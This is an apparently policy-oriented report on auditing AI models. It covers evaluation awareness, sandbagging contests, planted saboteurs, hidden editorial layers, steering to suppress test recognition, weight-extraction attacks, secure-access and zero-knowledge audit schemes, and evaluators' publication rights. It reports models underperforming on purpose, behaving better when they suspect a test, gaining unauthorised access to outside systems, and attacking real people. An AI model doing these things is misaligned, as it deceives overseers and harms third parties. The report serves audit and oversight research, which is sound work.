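If auditors can learn how a model makes decisions by asking it, they don't need to look inside. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled whether asking would work. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if oversight is low and the risk score is above 70. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some had no training in explaining them, and the rest confidently described a rule other than the one they followed.

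An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that were right, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
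| The best gradient-based tool | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Reading the explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were true. When they were missing or false, the best gradient-based tool added about four or five points to what the agent scored from the ten decisions alone, and the other kinds of internal tool added almost nothing. Gradients show how strongly each field in an application affects the decision. The other tools mostly showed which fields the model had read, which the agent already knew.

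The size of any such gain has a mathematical limit. If *I* is the information that an internal reading adds about the model's decision, over and above the examples and explanations, then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* ÷ 2)

with *I* measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). To gain five percentage points, a tool must supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. If it only repeats what the auditor could learn by asking, *I* is zero and so is the gain, however impressive the picture of the model's internals.

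Zhong and colleagues also found that internal access could replace some of the data, which is the trade-off that Goyal and colleagues' level curves describe. When the explanations were missing or false, the gradient-based tool's lead over the examples alone grew to about ten points if the agent saw three decisions instead of ten, and shrank as the agent saw more.

Knowing what kind of rule to look for helped almost as much. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree and used only the ten decisions scored 77.1 per cent when there were no explanations and 78.5 per cent when the explanations were false. The second score was about the same as that of the best internal tool. An auditor of a benefits system could gain as much from obtaining the written rules as from examining the model's internals.

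### Models that hide their abilities

A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest at Britain's AI Security Institute to see whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors.

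The auditing team first put 160 hours of work into reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models and declared only Cedar fit for release, though Cedar was underperforming on most of the tests.

The probes' warning about Cedar was correct. But probes also reacted to some of the harmless habits, and the auditors couldn't establish when to trust the probes, so they relied on the outputs instead. Deeper access had given them better evidence, but it didn't change their verdict.

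The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores sharply, and the auditors correctly identified it as underperforming. They also dropped their accusation against one harmless model but wrongly cleared the second underperformer, so their correct verdicts rose only from one to two. They hadn't had time to train the model they wrongly cleared on the one task where it was holding back. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

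Training recovered the full ability of both underperformers, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, by ten points in one case. This isn't a problem for an auditor judging whether a model is dangerous, who can take the highest score that training produces, whatever held the model back before. But an auditor who wants to accuse a model of deception has to rule out an innocent improvement, and the game produced no reliable way to do that.

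The contest had only one auditing team and few models, so it can't provide reliable error rates. It was also deliberately hard. In a practice round with simpler models, the auditors used black-box methods to catch one of two underperformers and accused no harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of two harmless models. Whether the models hid their behavior affected the results of these games at least as much as the auditors' access did.

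### Faults that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the fault, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary models. Gemma, for instance, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, saying that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. The names of the function's two settings, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts.

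The researchers automated this kind of investigation, which needs only black-box access and costs about one or two dollars per behaviour. They then tested whether three internal tools could help another model predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour: sparse features, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. With each tool, the model predicted no better than it did from the transcript alone. Some of the researchers had helped develop two of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

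The same kinds of tool had worked in earlier games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted fault stands out because it puts an idea into the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural fault is usually something in the prompt. Internal tools often showed both the cause and the behaviour but almost never showed that one led to the other. When a prompt change altered the behaviour, the written descriptions included the link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

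The test allowed only tools that read the model's internals, because changing the activations would have come close to running the experiment whose result the tools were meant to predict. Its results are therefore not evidence against swapping activations or fine-tuning. The test also covered only behaviour that someone could explain by editing a prompt, where outside testing is strong. Developers use internal tools mostly where they can't run such an experiment, for example to find out whether a model internally represents a situation as a test without revealing this in its output.

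In those cases the tools are harder to check. Anthropic (2026) used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples in which the method had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour, and found that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour. Such a tool may still save an investigator time.

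### Matching the access to the question

Testing outputs is enough when the rule is about outputs, such as a rule on selection rates, or when the auditor can test a suspected cause by editing the prompt. In these cases, an auditor with a limited budget should ask for more queries and realistic data before asking for activations. Black-box methods have also done best at uncovering planted secrets when the auditor can control how the model's replies begin and has help generating many varied attempts.

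Internal access is decisive when an honest system and a faulty one could produce the same outputs. Substituted answers are the clearest example, and hidden abilities are another. An auditor needs genuine activations to detect a substitution, and permission to fine-tune the model to bring out a hidden ability. A law that simply promises "white-box access" might provide the activations but not the permission to fine-tune.

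Neither kind of access yet lets auditors reliably detect unfamiliar kinds of lie, or faults that a model has been thoroughly trained to conceal. Probes that nearly always recognised one kind of lie failed on another, and in AuditBench no tool helped much with the models that were hardest to audit. If a company offers a lie detector as evidence of safety, a regulator should ask how well it detects kinds of lie that its developers didn't use in training, and how often it flags an honest model as lying.

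## Whether tests can be trusted when the developer or the model can tell they are tests

An audit finding is useful only if it holds for the system that people use. It may not hold if the developer gave the auditor a different system, or if the model detected signs of a test and behaved differently.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without seeing the software. But their measurements didn't reveal the cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. Engineers wrote the Volkswagen software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone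 intending it.

### Why outputs don't reveal the cause

A company usually adds several layers between a model and its users, such as hidden instructions, a document search, filters, and adjustments to the model's activations or output probabilities. If the finished product favours one brand, the cause could be the model's training or any of these layers. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that an auditor who sees only the outputs cannot, in general, identify the cause.

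Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend two brands of accounting software, A and B, but the deployed chatbot recommends A 80 per cent of the time. One explanation is a layer that reweights the model's probabilities:

*Q*(*w*) = *P*(*w*) × *r*(*w*), where *r*(*w*) = *Q*(*w*) ÷ *P*(*w*)

*P*(*w*) is the model's probability for the word *w*. The layer multiplies it by *r*(*w*), here 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, to give *Q*(*w*), the probability in the finished product. A different model with no such layer could produce the same probabilities if it had learned in training to recommend A 80 per cent of the time. The layer can produce any *Q*, provided the original model gives some probability to every word that *Q* does. The two systems then answer identically, so no number of queries can distinguish them.

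An auditor can still prove that the chatbot favours A, and a regulator can demand an explanation. But the auditor can't tell whether somebody sold the recommendation or the model learned the preference from its training data. As with the election chatbots, the weights don't include the added layers, so an auditor who studied only the weights might wrongly clear the company.

Camargo acknowledges presenting no evidence that any major company secretly slants its answers, but hidden adjustments are a practical possibility. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models, it would alter queries and steer the model in a narrow set of cases without telling users when it did so. After strong criticism, it made the intervention visible within 48 hours, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

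### Comparing the product with a reference model

Camargo suggests giving the same prompts to the production system and to a reference model, and measuring how far their answers differ:

Δ(*x*) = *D*(*P*_production(· | *x*), *P*_reference(· | *x*))

Here *x* is the prompt, each *P* is the set of probabilities for all possible answers, and *D* measures the distance between the two sets. One choice for *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For the accounting software, that gives ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Identical systems score 0, and systems with no answers in common score 1.

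The developer has to supply the reference, which should be the model it claims to deploy, running in a setting where the auditor knows about every other layer. The auditor also needs to know the instructions and settings in use on the day of the test, which a good audit trail would show. Ideally, the reference and the deployed system would both provide output probabilities.

Many products return only text, so the auditor has to repeat each question and count the answers. The sample-size formula used earlier for the hiring tool gives about 36 runs on each system to distinguish 80 per cent from 50 per cent, and about 9,800 to distinguish 52 per cent from 50 per cent. A small audit could therefore miss a slight commercial tilt, unless the auditor combines results from many questions.

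Camargo also recommends varying the language, region, account and conversation history, and checking whether the differences cluster around subjects such as politics or particular companies. If the product favoured brand A only for accounts in one country, the auditor would have good reason to ask whether it has a rule for that country.

A legitimate safety filter also creates a gap, so a gap doesn't prove wrongdoing. To find which layer is responsible, the developer could let the auditor add the declared layers, one at a time, to the reference. If a gap remained with all of them in place, something undeclared would probably be causing it.

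A dishonest developer could defeat the comparison by supplying a reference with the same slant as the product. The auditor therefore needs some assurance about which model is running. This could be a cryptographic proof of the model's identity, or genuine activations like those that exposed substituted answers in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

### How often models suspect a test

"Evaluation awareness" is researchers' term for a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Alignment evaluations test whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in such an evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it, according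 to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

Anthropic's own measure is narrower. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Anthropic counts only transcripts that score 6 or more, meaning that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice. The figure is 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. It was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

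A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent. The silence needn't be deliberate, since a model may have no reason to mention it. But an auditor who searches only for explicit mentions will greatly underestimate how often the model recognises a test.

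These rates count different things, so they can't be read as a trend. But evaluation awareness has risen in more than one company's models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

Developers may find it hard to train away a model's ability to recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models. In one family for which several stages of training were available, the awareness was already present after the initial training on text, grew stronger when the developer trained the model on example answers, and then stayed about the same.

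### What suspicion implies about conduct

The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in use. Considering the possibility of a test is weaker than believing in it, and even a firm belief may not change what a model does. The effect depends on two differences:

misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in tests = (*t* − *u*) × (*m*₀ − *m*₁)

- *t* is the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and *u* is the share of real tasks in which it does.
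- *m*₁ is the rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test, and *m*₀ is the rate when it doesn't.

This assumes that suspicion has the same effect on the model's behaviour in tests and real tasks. Suppose the model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of tests (*t* = 0.96) and 10 per cent of real tasks, and misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when suspicious and 5 per cent otherwise. It will then misbehave in about 1.2 per cent of tests but 4.6 per cent of real tasks. If suspicion does not change its behaviour, the two rates are equal, however many tests it recognises.

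The British finding gives only *t*, but it still makes a clean result less reassuring. If a model considers the possibility of a test in 96 per cent of 500 test runs, only about 20 runs show how it behaves when it does not. Even if all 20 are clean, its true rate of misbehaviour in those conditions could be as high as 14 per cent.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take improper shortcuts. The model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work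 took only a couple of days, and real tests are seldom labelled so plainly.

Models can also look worse in tests than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In the tests, agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. Giving it the correct objective and giving it an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

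An agent that meets a locked folder, for example, might try to get around the lock if it thinks the test measures persistence, but stop if it thinks the test measures caution. Such guesses may also explain the drop in Fable 5.2's shortcuts, because the added sentence revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's real-world cases were similar to the tests but not identical, so some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty.

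A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a British government test in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In these simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its stated belief in a simulation doesn't fully explain what it did. The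 researchers advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it thinks nothing is real.

That advice makes bad results easier to interpret than good ones. Anthropic's 43 per cent figure doesn't help much in interpreting good results, because a reading can connect awareness to a choice without showing what the model would otherwise have chosen. cheema criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

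### Suppressing the recognition of a test

An auditor with access to the model's internals can try to estimate this effect by making the model less aware of the test:

1. Record the model's activations on prompts that look like tests and on similar prompts that don't.
2. Find a direction *d*, scaled to length 1, that separates the two groups.
3. Run the safety test while removing that direction from the activations: *h′* = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*.
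4. Compare the model's conduct with its conduct in the ordinary test.

The product *h* · *d* measures how strongly the direction is present, so the third step reduces it to zero. Researchers sometimes subtract a fixed amount instead.

Anthropic's 2025 system card (its published account of a model's tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an early experiment on this problem. Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more in some cases, though Anthropic judged it no worse than earlier models. The result suggested that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests.

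Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to online notes, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, on the model's system card, suppression made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did in ordinary tests.

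The increase in misuse has two possible explanations. The model may have been refusing partly because it classified the requests as tests, or the suppression may have made it less likely to treat anything as suspicious, including requests from users with bad intentions. An auditor could test the second explanation by checking whether the altered model still spots a fraudulent invoice. Removing random directions of similar strength would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in any way.

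*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the technique to an open model with 49 billion parameters. Strengthening the model's awareness of being tested cut its self-preservation score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, so this awareness can substantially change how a model behaves. Suppressing it left the score almost unchanged, but that result is less informative. Words about testing appeared in only 0.8 per cent of the model's written reasoning to begin with, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

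A probe may find a direction that identifies tests but does not affect the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) also notes this weakness, which applies to probes in general. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a model's internal representations, written output and response to steering can be inconsistent with one another. If suppressing the direction changes nothing, the model may behave the same whether or not it represents the situation as a test, or the researchers may have removed the wrong direction.

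The technique would be useful in a current dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on the July incident, but that Anthropic and the British institute disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. If suppressing awareness of the test brought the attacks back, and random disturbances didn't, awareness would be the more likely explanation.

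An outside auditor needs permission to change the model's activations during a test, so an interface that only displays them isn't enough. Apollo Research warns that without such access, governments may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control. But suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't help if the developer supplies the wrong model, because the auditor would still be measuring that model's behavior.

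### Testing without announcing it

The simplest check on the developer is to test the product through ordinary accounts, without warning. The product then runs with the same instructions, filters and adjustments that other customers get, much as the Volkswagen researchers measured the car in normal driving. De la Fuente and colleagues similarly tested Meta's chatbot by hand. The developer might still single out an account that asks strange questions, so testers have another reason to vary accounts and regions.

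Using an ordinary account hides the tester from the company but doesn't make an artificial question look natural to the model. It also gives no access to models the company uses only internally, and a live product is a poor place to test for dangerous behaviour.

Making tasks realistic is meant to keep the model from suspecting a test. Changing a test's layout may be enough for a small model, but *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* found that larger models rely more on context to recognize tests. The story, files and other people in the task therefore have to be believable too. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison offers a way to check whether a test is realistic enough, because a model should make the same choices in a good test as in similar situations in real use.

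Some situations will always look suspicious. Few office workers get an unguarded chance to take over a company's computers, so a model may reasonably take such a scene for a test. Auditors could make the scene more convincing by connecting the model to real systems, but the four Anthropic incidents show who might be harmed as a result.

Monitoring after release addresses the problem of either the developer or the model recognising a test, because it records what the deployed system does on real tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that the main control effort should move from tests before release to gradual deployment, live monitoring, incident procedures and repeated authorisation. That is sensible for common, reversible faults, but monitoring may detect a fault too late if its first occurrence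 could cause a catastrophe.

The company also holds the records, and even an honest search can miss things. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of unintended internet access and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Monitoring may also become less reliable. The British institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

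A regulator checking a claim about a consumer chatbot should therefore start by testing it through ordinary accounts, and ask for a reference model if the results differ from the company's. For a claim that a powerful model won't turn against its overseers, it is better to confirm the model's identity, then combine realistic tasks with suppressing the internal direction that represents its suspicion of being tested. Good behavior under both methods is stronger evidence than under either alone because they can fail for different reasons: the task may not convince the model that it is real, or the direction may not capture the model's suspicion.

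## Whether access can be given safely and who controls the findings

An auditor has to change a model's activations to suppress its internal representation that it might be in a test, and an embedded evaluator has to read internal records and question engineers. Developers have serious reasons to hesitate to grant either kind of access, and those that agree usually want some control over what the auditor publishes.

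### What a developer stands to lose

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language models. About a week later, somebody posted them on an internet forum. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a pocket drive. A company can't recall a leaked copy of a model, and whoever has one can fine-tune away its safety training and run it without monitoring.

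*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its weights. Each extra person or machine with access gives attackers another target. The models that outsiders most want to examine are also the most capable ones, whose theft would do the most harm.

Trade secrets are even easier to carry away, because an evaluator can remember them. A rival could save months just by learning that an expensive training method didn't work. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take such information to competitors.

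Access to training data could also expose personal information about people who never agreed to an audit. An auditor who traces an answer back to its training documents could end up reading a stranger's medical history.

These are good reasons to control access, but black-box access isn't safe either. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train a small imitation called Alpaca for less than $600. The same year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output passages from its training data, some with personal details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200, as they report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

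Queries can even reveal weights. A language model's last step turns a list of *h* internal numbers, *x*, into one score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary:

*z* = *Wx*

*W* is a table of weights with *V* rows and *h* columns. *V* is usually much larger than *h*, so the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent directions. Someone who collects more than *h* lists can count those directions to find the model's internal width, then work out *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models for under $20 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

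Queries can expose a model's last layer or be used to train an imitation like Alpaca, which is much weaker than the original. Either leak is far less serious than the theft of all the weights, and developers already accept some leakage from millions of customers. A few vetted auditors with a limited number of queries would add little to that, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse them black-box access.

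### Running the auditor's analysis on the developer's machines

Casper and colleagues' answer to the risk of theft is de facto white-box access, which keeps the weights with the developer. In outline, it could work like this:

1. The developer loads the model on a machine it controls.
2. The auditor writes the analysis and tries it out on a small open model.
3. The developer's interface checks that the program uses only permitted operations, then runs it on the real model.
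4. The auditor receives the results, up to a fixed amount of data per day.
5. If the analysis involved fine-tuning, the altered copy stays on the machine until somebody deletes it.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, already lets researchers run experiments of this kind remotely on large open models.

The fourth step matters because a malicious program could output the weights. With a limit of 100 megabytes a day, copying a 130-gigabyte model would take 1,300 days. But the limit also restricts legitimate work. In a model of that size, one layer's activations take about 16 kilobytes per token, so 100 megabytes covers only about 6,000 tokens. A full set of gradients is as large as the model itself. The auditor therefore has to do most of the calculation on the developer's machine and take away summaries, such as a probe's AUROC or a ranking of documents by influence.

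This arrangement protects the weights well, but it exposes the auditor's methods. A developer that can read the auditor's programs could train its next model to pass them. The developer also controls the machine, so it could load a different model from the one its customers use. Even honest summaries reveal something about the architecture, and an attacker could gradually send out small pieces of the weights disguised as results.

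### Secure rooms and professional secrecy

Auditors can't talk to engineers through an interface, so developers bring them into their offices. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. American courts have used a stricter version for years in software disputes. The opposing side's expert reads the source code in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection, and can print only a few pages.

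A locked room stops evaluators from copying files, but not from remembering what they read. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed two further measures: having employees observe embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. But an engineer is less likely to admit that a monitor was off for a weekend if a colleague is listening, and tying evaluators to one laboratory at a time would worsen the shortage of qualified people and make it harder to compare companies.

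Other audited industries rely on legal duties to control what auditors disclose. A US bank examiner who discloses borrowers' names without permission commits a crime and can go to prison for up to a year. Accountants who audit listed American companies owe their clients confidentiality, but the law requires them to break it in some cases. If an auditor reports a serious illegal act to the board and the board doesn't act, the company has one business day to inform the securities regulator, and the auditor must do so if the company doesn't.

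AI evaluators mostly have only the first half of this arrangement, through non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but those examiners report to a public authority. Non-disclosure agreements also work only as a deterrent, because a court can award damages for a leak but can't undo it. Even then, a developer may struggle to prove where a rival learned the secret.

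### Proving an audit result without showing the model

Cryptography offers a way to avoid trusting the auditor with secrets at all. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended Kroll and colleagues' proposal for secret decision rules to the training of models. Their protocol, ZkAudit, has five steps:

1. The company publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and its weights.
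2. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights.
3. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program. The program might count how many men and women a hiring model selects from a set of CVs, or check whether the data contains a certain photograph.
4. The company runs the program privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that it ran the program correctly on the committed model or data.
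5. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights or the data.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, and their demonstrations included audits for copyright and censorship. Cost is the obstacle to using it on larger models, because the company has to turn every arithmetic step into a statement that others can check.

Proving what a finished model did with an input is much cheaper than proving how a company trained it. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on specialised hardware, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving a test with 1,000 questions would take up to 250 hours on one processor. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, that is about $500, which a company could afford. But the three million clean tests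 needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure would take up to 750,000 hours and cost up to $1.5 million, for a model much smaller than the leading ones.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested proofs of training on an image classifier with 10 million parameters, 1,300 times fewer than zkLLM's largest model. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, so 10,000 steps would take more than three months. On those figures, a regulator can't practically require a developer to prove how it trained a large language model this way.

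The proofs keep the weights and data secret, but ZkAudit discloses the architecture, which some developers also guard. The proofs don't show that the company included every document in the data it committed to. They show that customers get the same model only if the company also attaches proofs to the answers it sends them. A proof that a model passed a test is only as informative as the test, and the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Above all, an auditor has to know in advance what to ask. Until METR explored Anthropic's monitoring, no outsider would have thought to request a proof about the setting that switched the monitoring off.

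### Who approves the report

A developer that shares secrets with an evaluator will want to review the report before it is published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers had to submit research for OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. OpenAI's confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

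Anthropic and OpenAI changed their public position in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

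Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

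Anthropic's reply doesn't fit all of its earlier agreements. A week after the Reuters story, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the company's August report. In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although METR had already reviewed several of the company's reports. Anthropic didn't use either right, and its feedback led only to minor changes, even though METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So an evaluator can publish severe criticism under a contract that would let the company stop it, but readers can't tell how many reviews were vetoed or what criticisms evaluators left out to avoid a veto.

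### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, while these talks were going on, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Stephen Casper, Miles Brundage and Joy Buolamwini, whose own work supports quite different kinds of audit. They set five conditions:

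- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each developer embeds more than one organisation, and evaluators can report where they disagree with one another or with employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board promptly and without a filter.
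- **Protection from retaliation.** Developers can't punish unflattering conclusions with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that doesn't dry up after one.
- **Access.** Evaluators get what the developer's own senior risk assessors get, including private conversations with staff, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter does accept time-limited redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The exception for intellectual property could be broad. As another person told Reuters, what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, knowing how much computing power went into a training run would help a rival, but it would also help an evaluator judge how fast the model's abilities might grow.

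### What the new agreements allow

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's new access. It argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so evaluators should see the information and give the public their evidence and conclusions. A month later, OpenAI listed protocols for its four assessors that cover publication, disclosure periods, statements by employees and conflicts of interest. One assessor, Apollo Research, announced that it will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and monitoring.

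The table compares these terms with the two older arrangements.

| Arrangement | The developer's power over the report | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Approves it in writing | Little, since the terms are confidential |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Can veto it or redact anything | What rights Anthropic had and whether it used them |
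| METR's team inside Anthropic | No veto; can require cuts in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Whether METR thinks a cut was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Can request cuts of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Can request cuts of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Whether the cuts affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

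Evaluators have gained much more control over their findings in a year. None of the three newest arrangements gives the developer a general veto, and all of them let the evaluator tell readers that something has been left out. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

Two of OpenAI's terms still restrict the findings that embedded evaluators are best placed to make. Under the first, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor failed for two days during a training run. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs no longer exist and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that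 this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from office rumours, and NPR reports OpenAI's assurance that there is a process for getting formal confirmation, but OpenAI decides whether to give it.

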